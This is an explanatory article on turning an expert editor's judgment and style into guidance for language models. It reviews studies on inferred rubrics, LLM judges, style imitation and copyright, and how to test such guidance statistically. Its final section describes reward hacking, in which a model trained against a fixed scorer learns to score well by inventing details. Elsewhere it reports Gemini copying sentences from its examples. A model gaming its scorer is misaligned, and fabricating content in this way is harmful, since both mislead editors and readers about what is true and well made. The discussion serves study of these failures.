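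Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, the guidance was unreliable and the replies scored around or below the experts' level. With larger samples, the replies scored consistently higher, until adding more conversations made little difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had learned how experts decide and was not just copying their style. The levelling off may also mean that a short list of general steps can't hold much more. The eight steps include offering an example, but they don't cover when a drawing will help a child more than a question.

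### A model marking its own work

In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first test and scored everything. It rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above its own unguided replies and 0.68 points below the replies it wrote with the free-form guidance.

Human raters in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues produced a quite different ranking. They gave the experts' replies an average of 1.02 and GPT-4's unguided replies 0.51. GPT-4 scored 0.83 when it received the decisions an expert had made for that conversation, 0.84 when it made its own decisions using the framework, and 0.26 when the decisions were chosen at random. GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-4o, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. They also used the framework differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from each menu before it wrote a reply, while Cho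 and colleagues put the menus in the prompt and asked for just the reply. The framework may work better when the model has to make each choice before replying.

To check GPT-4o's scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight people with maths tutoring experience rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.707 overall, 0.787 for caring and 0.541 for usefulness. The tutors' average usefulness ratings were reliable, so noise in them doesn't fully explain the lower correlation, and GPT-4o seems to score usefulness somewhat differently than the tutors do. Forty replies, spread across every kind of guidance and both novices and experts, are also too few to confirm a quarter-point difference.

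When Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescored the replies, the pattern was much the same. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favouring its own writing, although models from different companies can share preferences that people don't have. The results changed when Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, handled every stage. Its replies were better with the interview framework than with any guidance it had inferred.

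Only the interview framework has evidence from real students. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built on the framework, that suggests replies to tutors during live sessions. The team randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without it. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson, or 9 points if the tutor had a low rating to begin with. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. The team had planned to measure end-of-year results but couldn't, because students often switched between tutors with and without the tool.

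Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The researchers count a bare "Good job" as a poor reply because it does nothing for the student's understanding. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, similar phrases probably helped raise the caring score, though they usually opened a longer reply. The trial didn't include inferred guidance, which might have helped students just as much. But it does show that a higher caring score can't replace evidence of learning.

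### Criteria for judging

Other researchers have compared human and machine-made criteria for judging text, where they can check the results against people's choices. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a judge on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers in which superficial features often mislead a judge. The model picked the better answer 55.2% of the time without a rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself after seeing only the question, and 83.1% with rubrics that people had written for each question.

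Criteria inferred from choices closed almost all of this gap. Sun and colleagues showed a model many pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and asked what set the two apart, which produced about a thousand criteria. For each new question, a small network picks six criteria and weights them, and the judge using them was 82.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when they asked the model what makes a good answer instead of what separates the two, and to 64.3% when they kept the six criteria but weighted them equally.

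The method used more than 36,000 judged pairs, far more than one expert could supply, so an editor can't expect the same result from her archive. Even with that much data, the inferred criteria didn't reproduce the human ones. The two kinds of rubric gave different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Always choosing the right rubric for each pair would have given correct verdicts on 96% of all pairs.

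In one of these disagreements, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. One answer listed suggestions, and the other gave the revised text. The inferred criteria favoured the list for its clear structure. The human rubric correctly favoured the revised text because it included a check for a revised self-introduction. In another disagreement, a user wanted a short, polite email. The human rubric rewarded completeness and favoured a longer email that raised topics the user hadn't asked about, while the inferred criteria correctly penalised the extra material.

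Poor criteria can do worse than nothing. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested two small judge models on pairs where the worse answer has the more appealing style. Most rubrics that the models wrote for themselves barely changed their verdicts. The researchers then had GPT-5 pick out good and bad rubrics and compared their effects:

| Judge model | No rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
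| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

The contrast is large partly because GPT-5 graded each rubric on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Still, the poor rubrics made both judges less accurate than they were without a rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained the judge to decide first whether a rubric is helpful or misleading, and to ignore misleading ones. This raised the Qwen3 judge's accuracy on the full benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%. An editor's stated reasons could mislead a judge in the same way, and the judge would have even less reason to reject them if the prompt attributed them to an expert.

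In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), three engineers explained their choices between pieces of code, on 30 pairs from each of three datasets. GPT-4o separately proposed criteria based on how the code in each pair differed. The team then merged the two lists, so the results don't show which list better predicted developers' choices.

The study does show that people and models can weight the same criteria very differently. When judging code suggested to complete a file, for example, developers gave more weight than the models did to whether the code was explicit and clear, and less to whether it matched the expected logic. In chat, the models gave more weight to long explanations than developers did. Across the three datasets, eight criteria had significant gaps. GPT-4o's instructions were to avoid obvious qualities such as clarity,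 yet clarity was one of the main differences. So an expert's obvious reason may be worth keeping, and her choices are needed to find out how much it counts. Equal weights worked well when psychologists predicted grades from a few test scores, but worked badly with Sun and colleagues' criteria.

### Adding reasons to choices

A company doesn't have to choose between reasons and choices, because it can train a model on both. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tried this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, they also trained the model to produce a reason for the preference. In simplified form, training tries to increase

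log P(choice) + γ · log P(reason | choice)

where γ sets how much the reasons count. On one dataset, a model trained on 3,000 pairs with reasons did about as well as one trained on 9,000 pairs without them. Both beat the starting model in about 60% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Saving two-thirds of the judgments would matter a lot to a busy expert. But language models inferred these reasons after seeing which answer won, and in the main experiments the model that wrote the reasons was then trained on them. The reasons helped without adding anything new from a person. Because of the cost, Just and colleagues didn't collect human explanations. General reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, also helped the model learn faster than detailed ones, probably because they applied to more pairs, so an editor's most distinctive reasons may be the slowest to learn this way.

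The reasons had to be right. When the researchers shuffled them so that each one belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the resulting model won 10%. An editor's explanations would rarely be that wrong, but training on them without checking that they fit her choices would be risky.

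### Where human reasons still win

In Sun and colleagues' tests, human rubrics had the clearest advantage over inferred criteria on safety questions, where the judge was right 92.5% of the time with human rubrics and 83.8% with inferred criteria. On every other type of question, the two were within about three percentage points. Sun and colleagues think people are still better at capturing rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when a model should refuse a request. A model looking for patterns in past choices will find few examples of such distinctions, and a rule that applies to one pair in a thousand does little for its average accuracy.

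An editor's archive can also lack evidence of rules she knows well. If no writer has ever tried to name a source who was promised anonymity, none of her edits will show that this is forbidden, but she could state the rule in ten seconds. Her interview time is probably best used for rules like this and for what she takes for granted about the job, such as whether a writer who asks for help wants suggestions or a finished draft. The model can look for patterns in her ordinary edits without her help.

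## Imitating an expert's style from examples

An editor who can't explain her judgment and has no time to compare drafts can still hand over a folder of finished articles for a language model to imitate. People often try this first because it takes minutes and requires no new work from her. How closely the model matches their style depends heavily on whether the articles are put in the prompt or used for training, and even a very close match may not include her judgment.

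### Setting up an imitation

The first step is to decide whose writing to use as examples. An editor's own articles show how she writes, but she may be happy to publish writing quite unlike hers. If the goal is to produce drafts she will approve, articles she edited are probably better examples, even though several people wrote them.

The next step is to separate style from content. If a model imitates an editor but writes about a different subject, it is hard to tell whether the result differs from her work in style or just in topic. Researchers therefore usually hold back one of the author's texts and have a language model summarise it. The model under test receives the summary and a few of the author's other texts, and writes its own version, which the researchers compare with the original. The summary should avoid the author's wording, because any phrase it quotes gives the model part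 of the text it is supposed to write itself.

There may be few examples of an expert's style to work from. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) uses only three abstracts per author, and points out that broad qualities such as sentiment are much easier to control than one person's style.

### Measuring the likeness

Researchers test imitations with tools that forensic linguists use to work out who wrote a disputed text. An authorship attribution model learns from texts by a fixed group of people, then ranks them as possible authors of a new text. An authorship verification model predicts whether the same person wrote two texts. Both kinds of model use anything that separates the authors, including subject matter. If only one journalist in the group covers copper mining, the word "copper" is enough to identify that journalist, and an imitation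 about copper will pass even if its style is wrong.

Embedding distance doesn't require a fixed group. The embeddings come from a network trained to place texts by the same person close together. The usual measure is cosine distance,

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the two texts. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Copying whole sentences from the exemplars also lowers the distance, so a very good score may be a sign of plagiarism.

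Some researchers count features, such as punctuation and types of word, or measure how many words the imitation shares with the original. Others use AI detectors, which estimate whether a person wrote the text but not which person.

Asking experts to choose between imitations without knowing who wrote them comes closest to measuring what matters to a publication, but it is slow and expensive. Experts who read only a short passage may also favour the more polished imitation.

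### A few examples in the prompt

Public figures are relatively easy to imitate because models have already read so much of their work. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on 400 ordinary writers instead. Each model saw five random samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. The table shows how often an attribution model ranked the right person among its top five candidates when Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, wrote the texts:

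| Type of writing | Author's own texts | Imitations using five samples | Texts written from the summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Emails | 80% | 60% | 29% |
| Blog posts | 96% | 44% | 20% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 36% | 19% |

The last column shows how much topic can inflate this measure. Even when Gemini was given no samples of the journalists' writing, the attribution model included the right journalist 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the 92% for news is weak evidence of imitation. The samples made the biggest difference for emails. Imitations of blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally, scored well below real ones.

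Going from two samples to ten barely changed any of the measures. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text lowered attribution, from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples hides the variety in a person's style. But a separate measure based on counting features of style hardly changed, so the imitations may not have become less like the author's writing.

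The measures can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers chose samples of about the same length as the new forum post, the share of imitations that passed an AI detector rose from 11% to 52%, but the share that matched the right author on counted features fell from 72% to 57%. Choosing exemplars by one such score would therefore be a mistake. The study also had no human judges, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

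A later result also suggests that a handful of examples is enough. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. They suspect that more excerpts added little information and may have been too much for the model to handle. Their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones and wrote only academic paper titles, news headlines and tweets. Five is a sensible place to start, but a larger model writing whole articles might benefit from more.

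In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product. The researchers chose the 100 reviewers whose writing was most consistent, which should have made the task easier.

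On the paper's embedding measure, two reviews by the same person are typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. A cut-off of 0.265 best separates the two groups. Gemini's imitations averaged 0.30 from the reviewer's own writing, and 32.5% of them fell below the cut-off. Claude's averaged 0.38, and 2.5% fell below it. The other four models all averaged above 0.4, and neither version of GPT 5.2 produced any imitations below the cut-off. Most of the models' imitations were therefore at least as far from the reviewer's own writing as a stranger's review would be. On a map of all the reviews, most models' texts formed their own clusters, away from the reviews by the people they were imitating.

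Gemini's lead came largely from copying. It reproduced 743 sentences exactly across 200 reviews with the simpler of two prompts, and 690 with a prompt that told it not to copy. For comparison, the researchers split each person's six reviews into two halves and found 58 sentences that appeared in both, across all 100 people. Gemini also adapted sentences to fit the new product. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

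The 58 repeated sentences show that people reuse their own phrases, and most of the other models did so less than the people they were imitating. Forbidding all repetition may therefore remove part of someone's style. A company could instead let the model reuse habitual phrases but check its drafts for longer passages copied from the examples.

More detailed prompts made little difference. The longer prompt told the models to match sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone. It reduced the distance by less than 0.02 for four of the six models and increased it by 0.085 for Grok 4.1 Fast. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested four approaches, from a plain request to elaborate role-playing instructions, and GPT-4o's imitations still failed to fool verification systems. Gupta and Ishihara note that other researchers'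 deliberate attacks on such systems have succeeded up to 78% of the time, so these failures don't prove that imitation by prompting is impossible. AI companies have also released stronger models since this comparison.

Consistent writers were easier to imitate, which is the most useful finding for choosing examples. The effect was clear for five of the six models, whereas having an unusual style made no clear difference. An editor who writes brisk news stories and leisurely profiles should probably keep a separate set of examples for each. The articles within a set should be similar in style but cover different subjects.

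### Trained writers against models

Classifiers may pick up differences that no reader would notice or care about. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people judge the imitations. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to compete with three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

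The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Virginia Woolf. The writers and the models got the same instructions, which consisted of 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare these instructions. The writers chose which authors to imitate, could take as long as they liked and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. The researchers paired each of these with a passage from one of the models.

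The same 28 writers then judged the pairs, though never their own work, without knowing which passage came from a model. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to its style. A group of 516 university-educated readers did the same.

In a second stage, the researchers trained GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors. They cut each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to reproduce each excerpt from its description, excluding from the training data the passages they would use in the test. Each of the 30 models wrote one new passage, which the judges compared with the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

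Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same experiment with 131 general readers and counted the majority verdict on each pair. The table shows how often the majority preferred the model's passage:

| Judges and question | Examples in the prompt | Trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer in style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Experts: better written | 17.3% | 62.2% |
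| General readers: closer in style | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| General readers: better written | 56.0% | 68.9% |

When prompted with twenty excerpts and a careful description of the style, the models lost badly among experts. The same experts usually preferred the model that had been fine-tuned. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. But GPT-4o's results among experts show much the same change. It won 12% of its comparisons when prompted and about five times that share after fine-tuning.

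The headline figures in the larger analysis are easy to misread. Experts judging style picked the fine-tuned models about 74% of the time, or roughly 2.85 times as often as the human. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the model's odds (2.85 to 1) divided by the human's (1 to 2.85). Dividing them squares 2.85, which gives about 8.

On quality, the experts favoured the fine-tuned models in 58% of their individual choices (plausible range about 52% to 63%), a much smaller advantage than on style. That range allows for differences between judges, but the fine-tuned models produced only 30 passages in total, and a different 30 might have done better or worse.

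Two passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, one by a human and one by a fine-tuned model, both describe a missing companion named Sylvie, a statue in the woods and a craving for a berry. The human version is chatty and is interrupted by the remark "I don't know how to put it". The model's version uses long, balanced sentences, and one expert praised the rhythm of a line that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking".

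General readers mostly rewarded passages that were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. General readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa was about 0.1 when judging the prompted models, compared with 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality for experts. A company that wants to know whether a draft sounds like its editor shouldn't rely on general readers.

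Experts can miss things too. In interviews after the experiment, one writer worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over something more unusual. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the writers may also be poor at imitation. Nobody compared the quality of the models' passages with that of the original authors' work, because judges might have recognised the originals. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned models from 2024 could beat trained writers at short imitations, but it didn't test whether they could write as well as Robinson.

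### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning removed much of what made the models' writing recognizable as AI. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, passages that the detector scored as more likely to be AI were less popular with experts, but this link mostly disappeared afterward.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of habits such as clichés. Their figures support this only in part. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' preferences, and the three features they measured accounted for about 25% in total. Other features, perhaps rhythm or word choice, must account for the rest. A chatbot's usual voice comes from a great deal of training, so a few pages of examples may not override it.

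The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't cover planning a book, joining short passages together and editing them, which would be most of the work.

Authors with more books didn't get better imitations. But even for the author whose training cost the least, the cost implies nearly 900,000 tokens of training text, or several books' worth. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model would imitate an editor with a small archive, such as 40 newsletter articles.

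Zhang and colleagues come closer to that situation, since they fine-tuned their small models on at most 50 texts per author. On average, fine-tuning produced texts that shared more words with the authors' real ones than prompting with five examples did. With one model, fine-tuning scored 0.32 and prompting 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, titles and headlines are very short, and sharing words with the original is a crude test of style.

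They also propose a way to get much of the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. At each position *s* in the author's text, the program compares the model's prediction with the word the author used:

r_s = y_s − p_s

Here p_s lists the probability the model gave to every possible next word, and y_s has a 1 for the author's word and a 0 for all others. If the model gave the author's word a 20% chance, the entry for that word is 0.8. When the model later writes something new, the program adjusts its scores for the next word by

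Δz = η Σ M_s r_s

where η sets the strength of the adjustment and M_s estimates how much a correction at position *s* should carry over to the current sentence. To estimate M_s, the program runs the model ten times with random parts switched off, and checks whether its predictions in the two places change together. With the same model as before, this method scored 0.335 on average, slightly above fine-tuning. Two people who compared the outputs for style preferred it to fine-tuning in 31 of 50 cases, which could be chance. It also requires more control over the model than most commercial services allow.

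A company with a few dozen articles should probably start by putting examples in the prompt, since it can change them in a minute. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the archive is large, the style is settled and matching it closely is worth the extra work.

### Copyright in an author's work

American copyright law protects an author's words but not the author's style, so a passage doesn't infringe Robinson's copyright merely by sounding like her. Whether a developer may copy her books to train the model is a harder question.

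Under American law, copying can be legal if it counts as fair use. Courts consider four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. The US Copyright Office has suggested that AI could harm this market by flooding it with competing books, even if none of them copies a sentence, though it called this theory "uncharted territory". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted the theory in principle. He thought well-known authors would lose little, since their readers want their books in particular.

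Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, argue that their results contradict him, because readers liked imitations of exactly this kind of author. They conclude that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use. They think the fair use case is stronger for general-purpose models, because they have many other uses, and suggest that developers could block requests for imitations or that courts could require clear labels on AI writing.

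The opposing argument is that writers have always learned by imitation. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup wrote that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break the law. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that people read whereas AI systems copy, and that a model can train on 20 novels in three or four hours.

Their experiment is only indirect evidence of lost sales. Readers compared a model's writing with another imitator's, not with the author's own, and they didn't know that a machine had written one of the passages. Nobody had to pay for a book. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether readers would have the same preference if the machine's writing were labeled, though they think lower prices might attract readers anyway.

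In the United States, a company that trains a model on its own staff editor's work usually owns what the editor wrote as part of the job. But the editor's archive may also contain articles by freelancers who kept their copyright, so the company should check its contracts first. A separate risk is that the model might reproduce its examples as freely as Gemini did, which would copy an author's words as well as the style.

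### What a close imitation can miss

In most of these experiments, someone had already decided what the text should contain. Robinson had combined the berry, Sylvie and the statue in a passage of her own, and the human writer and the model only had to put them into words. Fine-tuning also trained the model to turn a description of each excerpt into finished prose, but not to decide what should happen in the excerpt. Editors regularly make that kind of decision. They decide what an article should lead with, whether its main claim is sound and whether to run it at all.

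Gupta and Ishihara did leave the content to the models, which can go wrong. One person had written, "There are a few things I didn't like about the oven". Gemini reused the sentence in a review of another product, which that person had never described, so the criticism wasn't based on any experience.

Finished work also contains far more evidence about surface habits than about choices of substance. Five articles of fifty sentences each give a model 250 examples of how an editor builds a sentence, but only five of how she chooses an opening. They leave out the openings she threw away and the articles she decided not to publish. Her edits preserve some of those rejected versions, which is one reason to learn from her edits as well. Adding her past verdicts to the prompt may not make up for the missing examples, since the models in TASTE did no better on average with example judgments and a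 rubric than with a rubric alone.

The model may also copy the exemplars' subject matter. If three of the five articles are about hospitals, it may put a nurse into a story about school budgets. Some developers try to prevent this with an instruction. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reproduces one to use the style of the examples while "not leaking any information" from them. Gemini's copying suggests that such instructions don't always work, so it is safer to choose exemplars on varied subjects as well.

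Suppose an editor's own articles usually open with a small physical detail, described in short sentences with a dry finish. A model receives five of them, along with a summary of a report on the shortage of nurses, and writes:

> The whiteboard on the ward lists six nurses for Saturday night. Two of them left in March, and nobody has had time to rub out their names.

This sounds like her, and an authorship classifier might well attribute it to her. It even seems to follow her principle about details that only reporting could supply. But the model invented the whiteboard, which wasn't in the summary, because her articles usually have a detail like it in that position. She would reject the draft as soon as she asked who had seen it. The company can give the model the reporter's notes and a rule to use only the details in them. The model couldn't have learned that rule from her articles alone,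 because they don't show which details came from notes and which ones she cut because nobody could confirm them.

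## Testing the guidance and keeping it current

A company that has interviewed its editor and studied her archive may end up with a page of principles, a few examples and a rule that every detail must come from the reporter's notes. This guidance can look convincing without improving what the model writes. Testing it takes a few hours of the editor's time and some care, because it is easy to design a test that the guidance passes for the wrong reason.

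### A test that a small team can run

The team should choose the held-out judgments before anyone writes the guidance, and hold out whole tasks instead of single pairs. For example, three drafts about the nursing shortage make three pairs. If two of those pairs helped shape a principle, the third is hardly a new test of that principle.

An LLM judge then predicts the editor's choice on every held-out pair four times: with a plain request to pick the better draft, with a generic rubric for good writing, with another editor's guidance, and with her own. If her guidance predicts her choices better than the plain request does, it has some effect. If it also beats the generic rubric, the interviews added something beyond general advice about writing. Only a win over the other editor's guidance suggests that it captured anything particular to her. The margin of that win will probably be small,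 because experts in the same field seem to share much of their taste.

The judge should see each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. The rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the check takes little effort.

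If the judge gives probabilities, the team can separate its preference from the effect of position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do this with log-odds. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds that the judge picks draft A when A comes first, and ℓ₂ the log-odds when A comes second. Then

preference = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2  position effect = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/2

Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance when it comes first (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% when it comes second (1 to 1). Its underlying preference for A is 2 to 1, or 67%, and coming first doubles a draft's odds. Zhang and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from forced choices how many pairs were really ties. If A wins 60% of the time, people may prefer A 60% of the time and B the other 40%, or they may prefer A 20% of the time and see no difference in the other 80%, which they split evenly. Asking people whether each choice was clear or close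 recovers some of this information.

Even careful people can put the better item first too often. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge 250 pairs of posters, logos, book covers and technical designs. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "A" would have got that score. One that looked for a telltale word in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Shuffling the order fixed the first problem, but five models still got every pair outside the visual category right because those pairs were too easy. A team can catch such mistakes by trying a few mindless rules on its own test, such as "pick the first draft" and "pick the longer one".

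The team should also check that the judge is using the guidance, for example by reversing a principle to see whether the verdicts change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the answers. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but this one reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on answers written by Gemma and 32.2% on answers written by Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them. In the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI, however, GPT-4o followed reversed preferences fairly well.

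Finally, the editor has to judge what the model writes, since guidance that helps a judge predict her verdicts may not help a model write better drafts. For each of perhaps 30 new assignments, the model writes one draft with her guidance and one with the generic rubric. Without knowing which is which, she picks the better one and says whether she would publish it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. Judges praised a feature when they thought a person had written it and criticised the same feature when they thought a model had. An editor who knew which draft used her guidance could easily be just as biased in its favour.

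### How much fifty pairs can show

Suppose the judge agrees with the editor on 35 of 50 held-out pairs, or 70%. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If the editor herself repeats only 80% of her verdicts, even perfect guidance would score no more than about 89%, so 70% may be better than it sounds.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that this formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. With 100 questions, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for a judge that gets 20 out of 20, because it gives a margin of zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 56% to 81% for 35 out of 50.

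This assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 50 pairs come from ten assignments, the judge may do well on all five pairs from one assignment and badly on all five from another. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each assignment, the 50 pairs give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 17 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters is also unreliable in small tests, so it is safer to use one pair per assignment.

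A test with 50 pairs therefore can't reliably detect small improvements. Suppose the generic rubric gets 30 of the 50 right and the editor's guidance gets 35. If they disagree on 15 pairs, her guidance is right on ten of those and the rubric on five. Two equally good sets of guidance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 20, which chance would be unlikely to produce. Measuring a single agreement rate of 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 pairs. A team with 50 can find out whether its guidance helps a great deal or is useless, but not which of two wordings of a principle works better.

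The team should compare versions of the guidance on one set of judgments and keep another set for a single final test. Trying many wordings on the same pairs inflates the best score. If ten versions are each really right 65% of the time, and their results are independent, the best will score about 75% on 50 pairs by luck.

### When the expert's criteria change

Guidance that passes this test in March can fail it in June because the editor has changed her mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw people's criteria change within a single judging session and called this criteria drift.

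The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Their task was to check how well GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people, companies and so on from 100 tweets.

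Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

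Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because the participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. The conclusion may be too strong for experts, since the participants were developers working on a task the researchers had chosen, and people usually revise their ideas when they start something new. An editor with thirty years' experience has presumably seen most of the faults junior writers produce, but not those of next year's model, so her criteria for model-written drafts are more likely to drift.

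No direct replication with experts seems to have been published. In the closest later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that was the same both times. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the true change could plausibly be from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's rating would have to move by 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

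The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who writes principles, since it suggests that people's priorities are steadier than their scores. But the researchers rated a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study couldn't show whether they had started to value any others.

Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the repeated idea's score rose by more. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16, with a plausible range from −0.77 to 0.45. A modest improvement is still possible, but without the repeated idea, the team would have credited the evaluator with a gain that may only reflect more generous scoring.

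A company can borrow this design by keeping 20 pairs that the editor judged at the start and showing them to her again every few months. If she normally repeats 80% of her verdicts, she should repeat about 16 of the 20. If her criteria hadn't changed, she would repeat 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a result that low means her criteria have probably changed and the guidance needs revising.

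### Outputs that score well and are not good

Guidance can also stop working even when the editor hasn't changed. Once a team uses a fixed scorer to choose drafts or train a model, the process favours drafts that score highly, including those that do so because of the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

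Part of the mechanism is simple selection. A draft's score reflects its real quality plus some error, so the top-scoring draft out of a hundred is probably good but has probably also been lucky. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal curve,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the error. If the two are equal, a draft that scores two points above average is on average only one point better.

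That alone would slow progress but not reverse it. Quality falls when the scorer makes its biggest errors on unusual drafts, because a long search turns up those drafts. For example, a scorer trained on honest articles may reward vivid physical details because the reporters had seen what they described. A model trained on its scores can get the same reward by inventing details, such as a whiteboard. TIGER's quality grades and length penalty are meant to limit this kind of exploitation.

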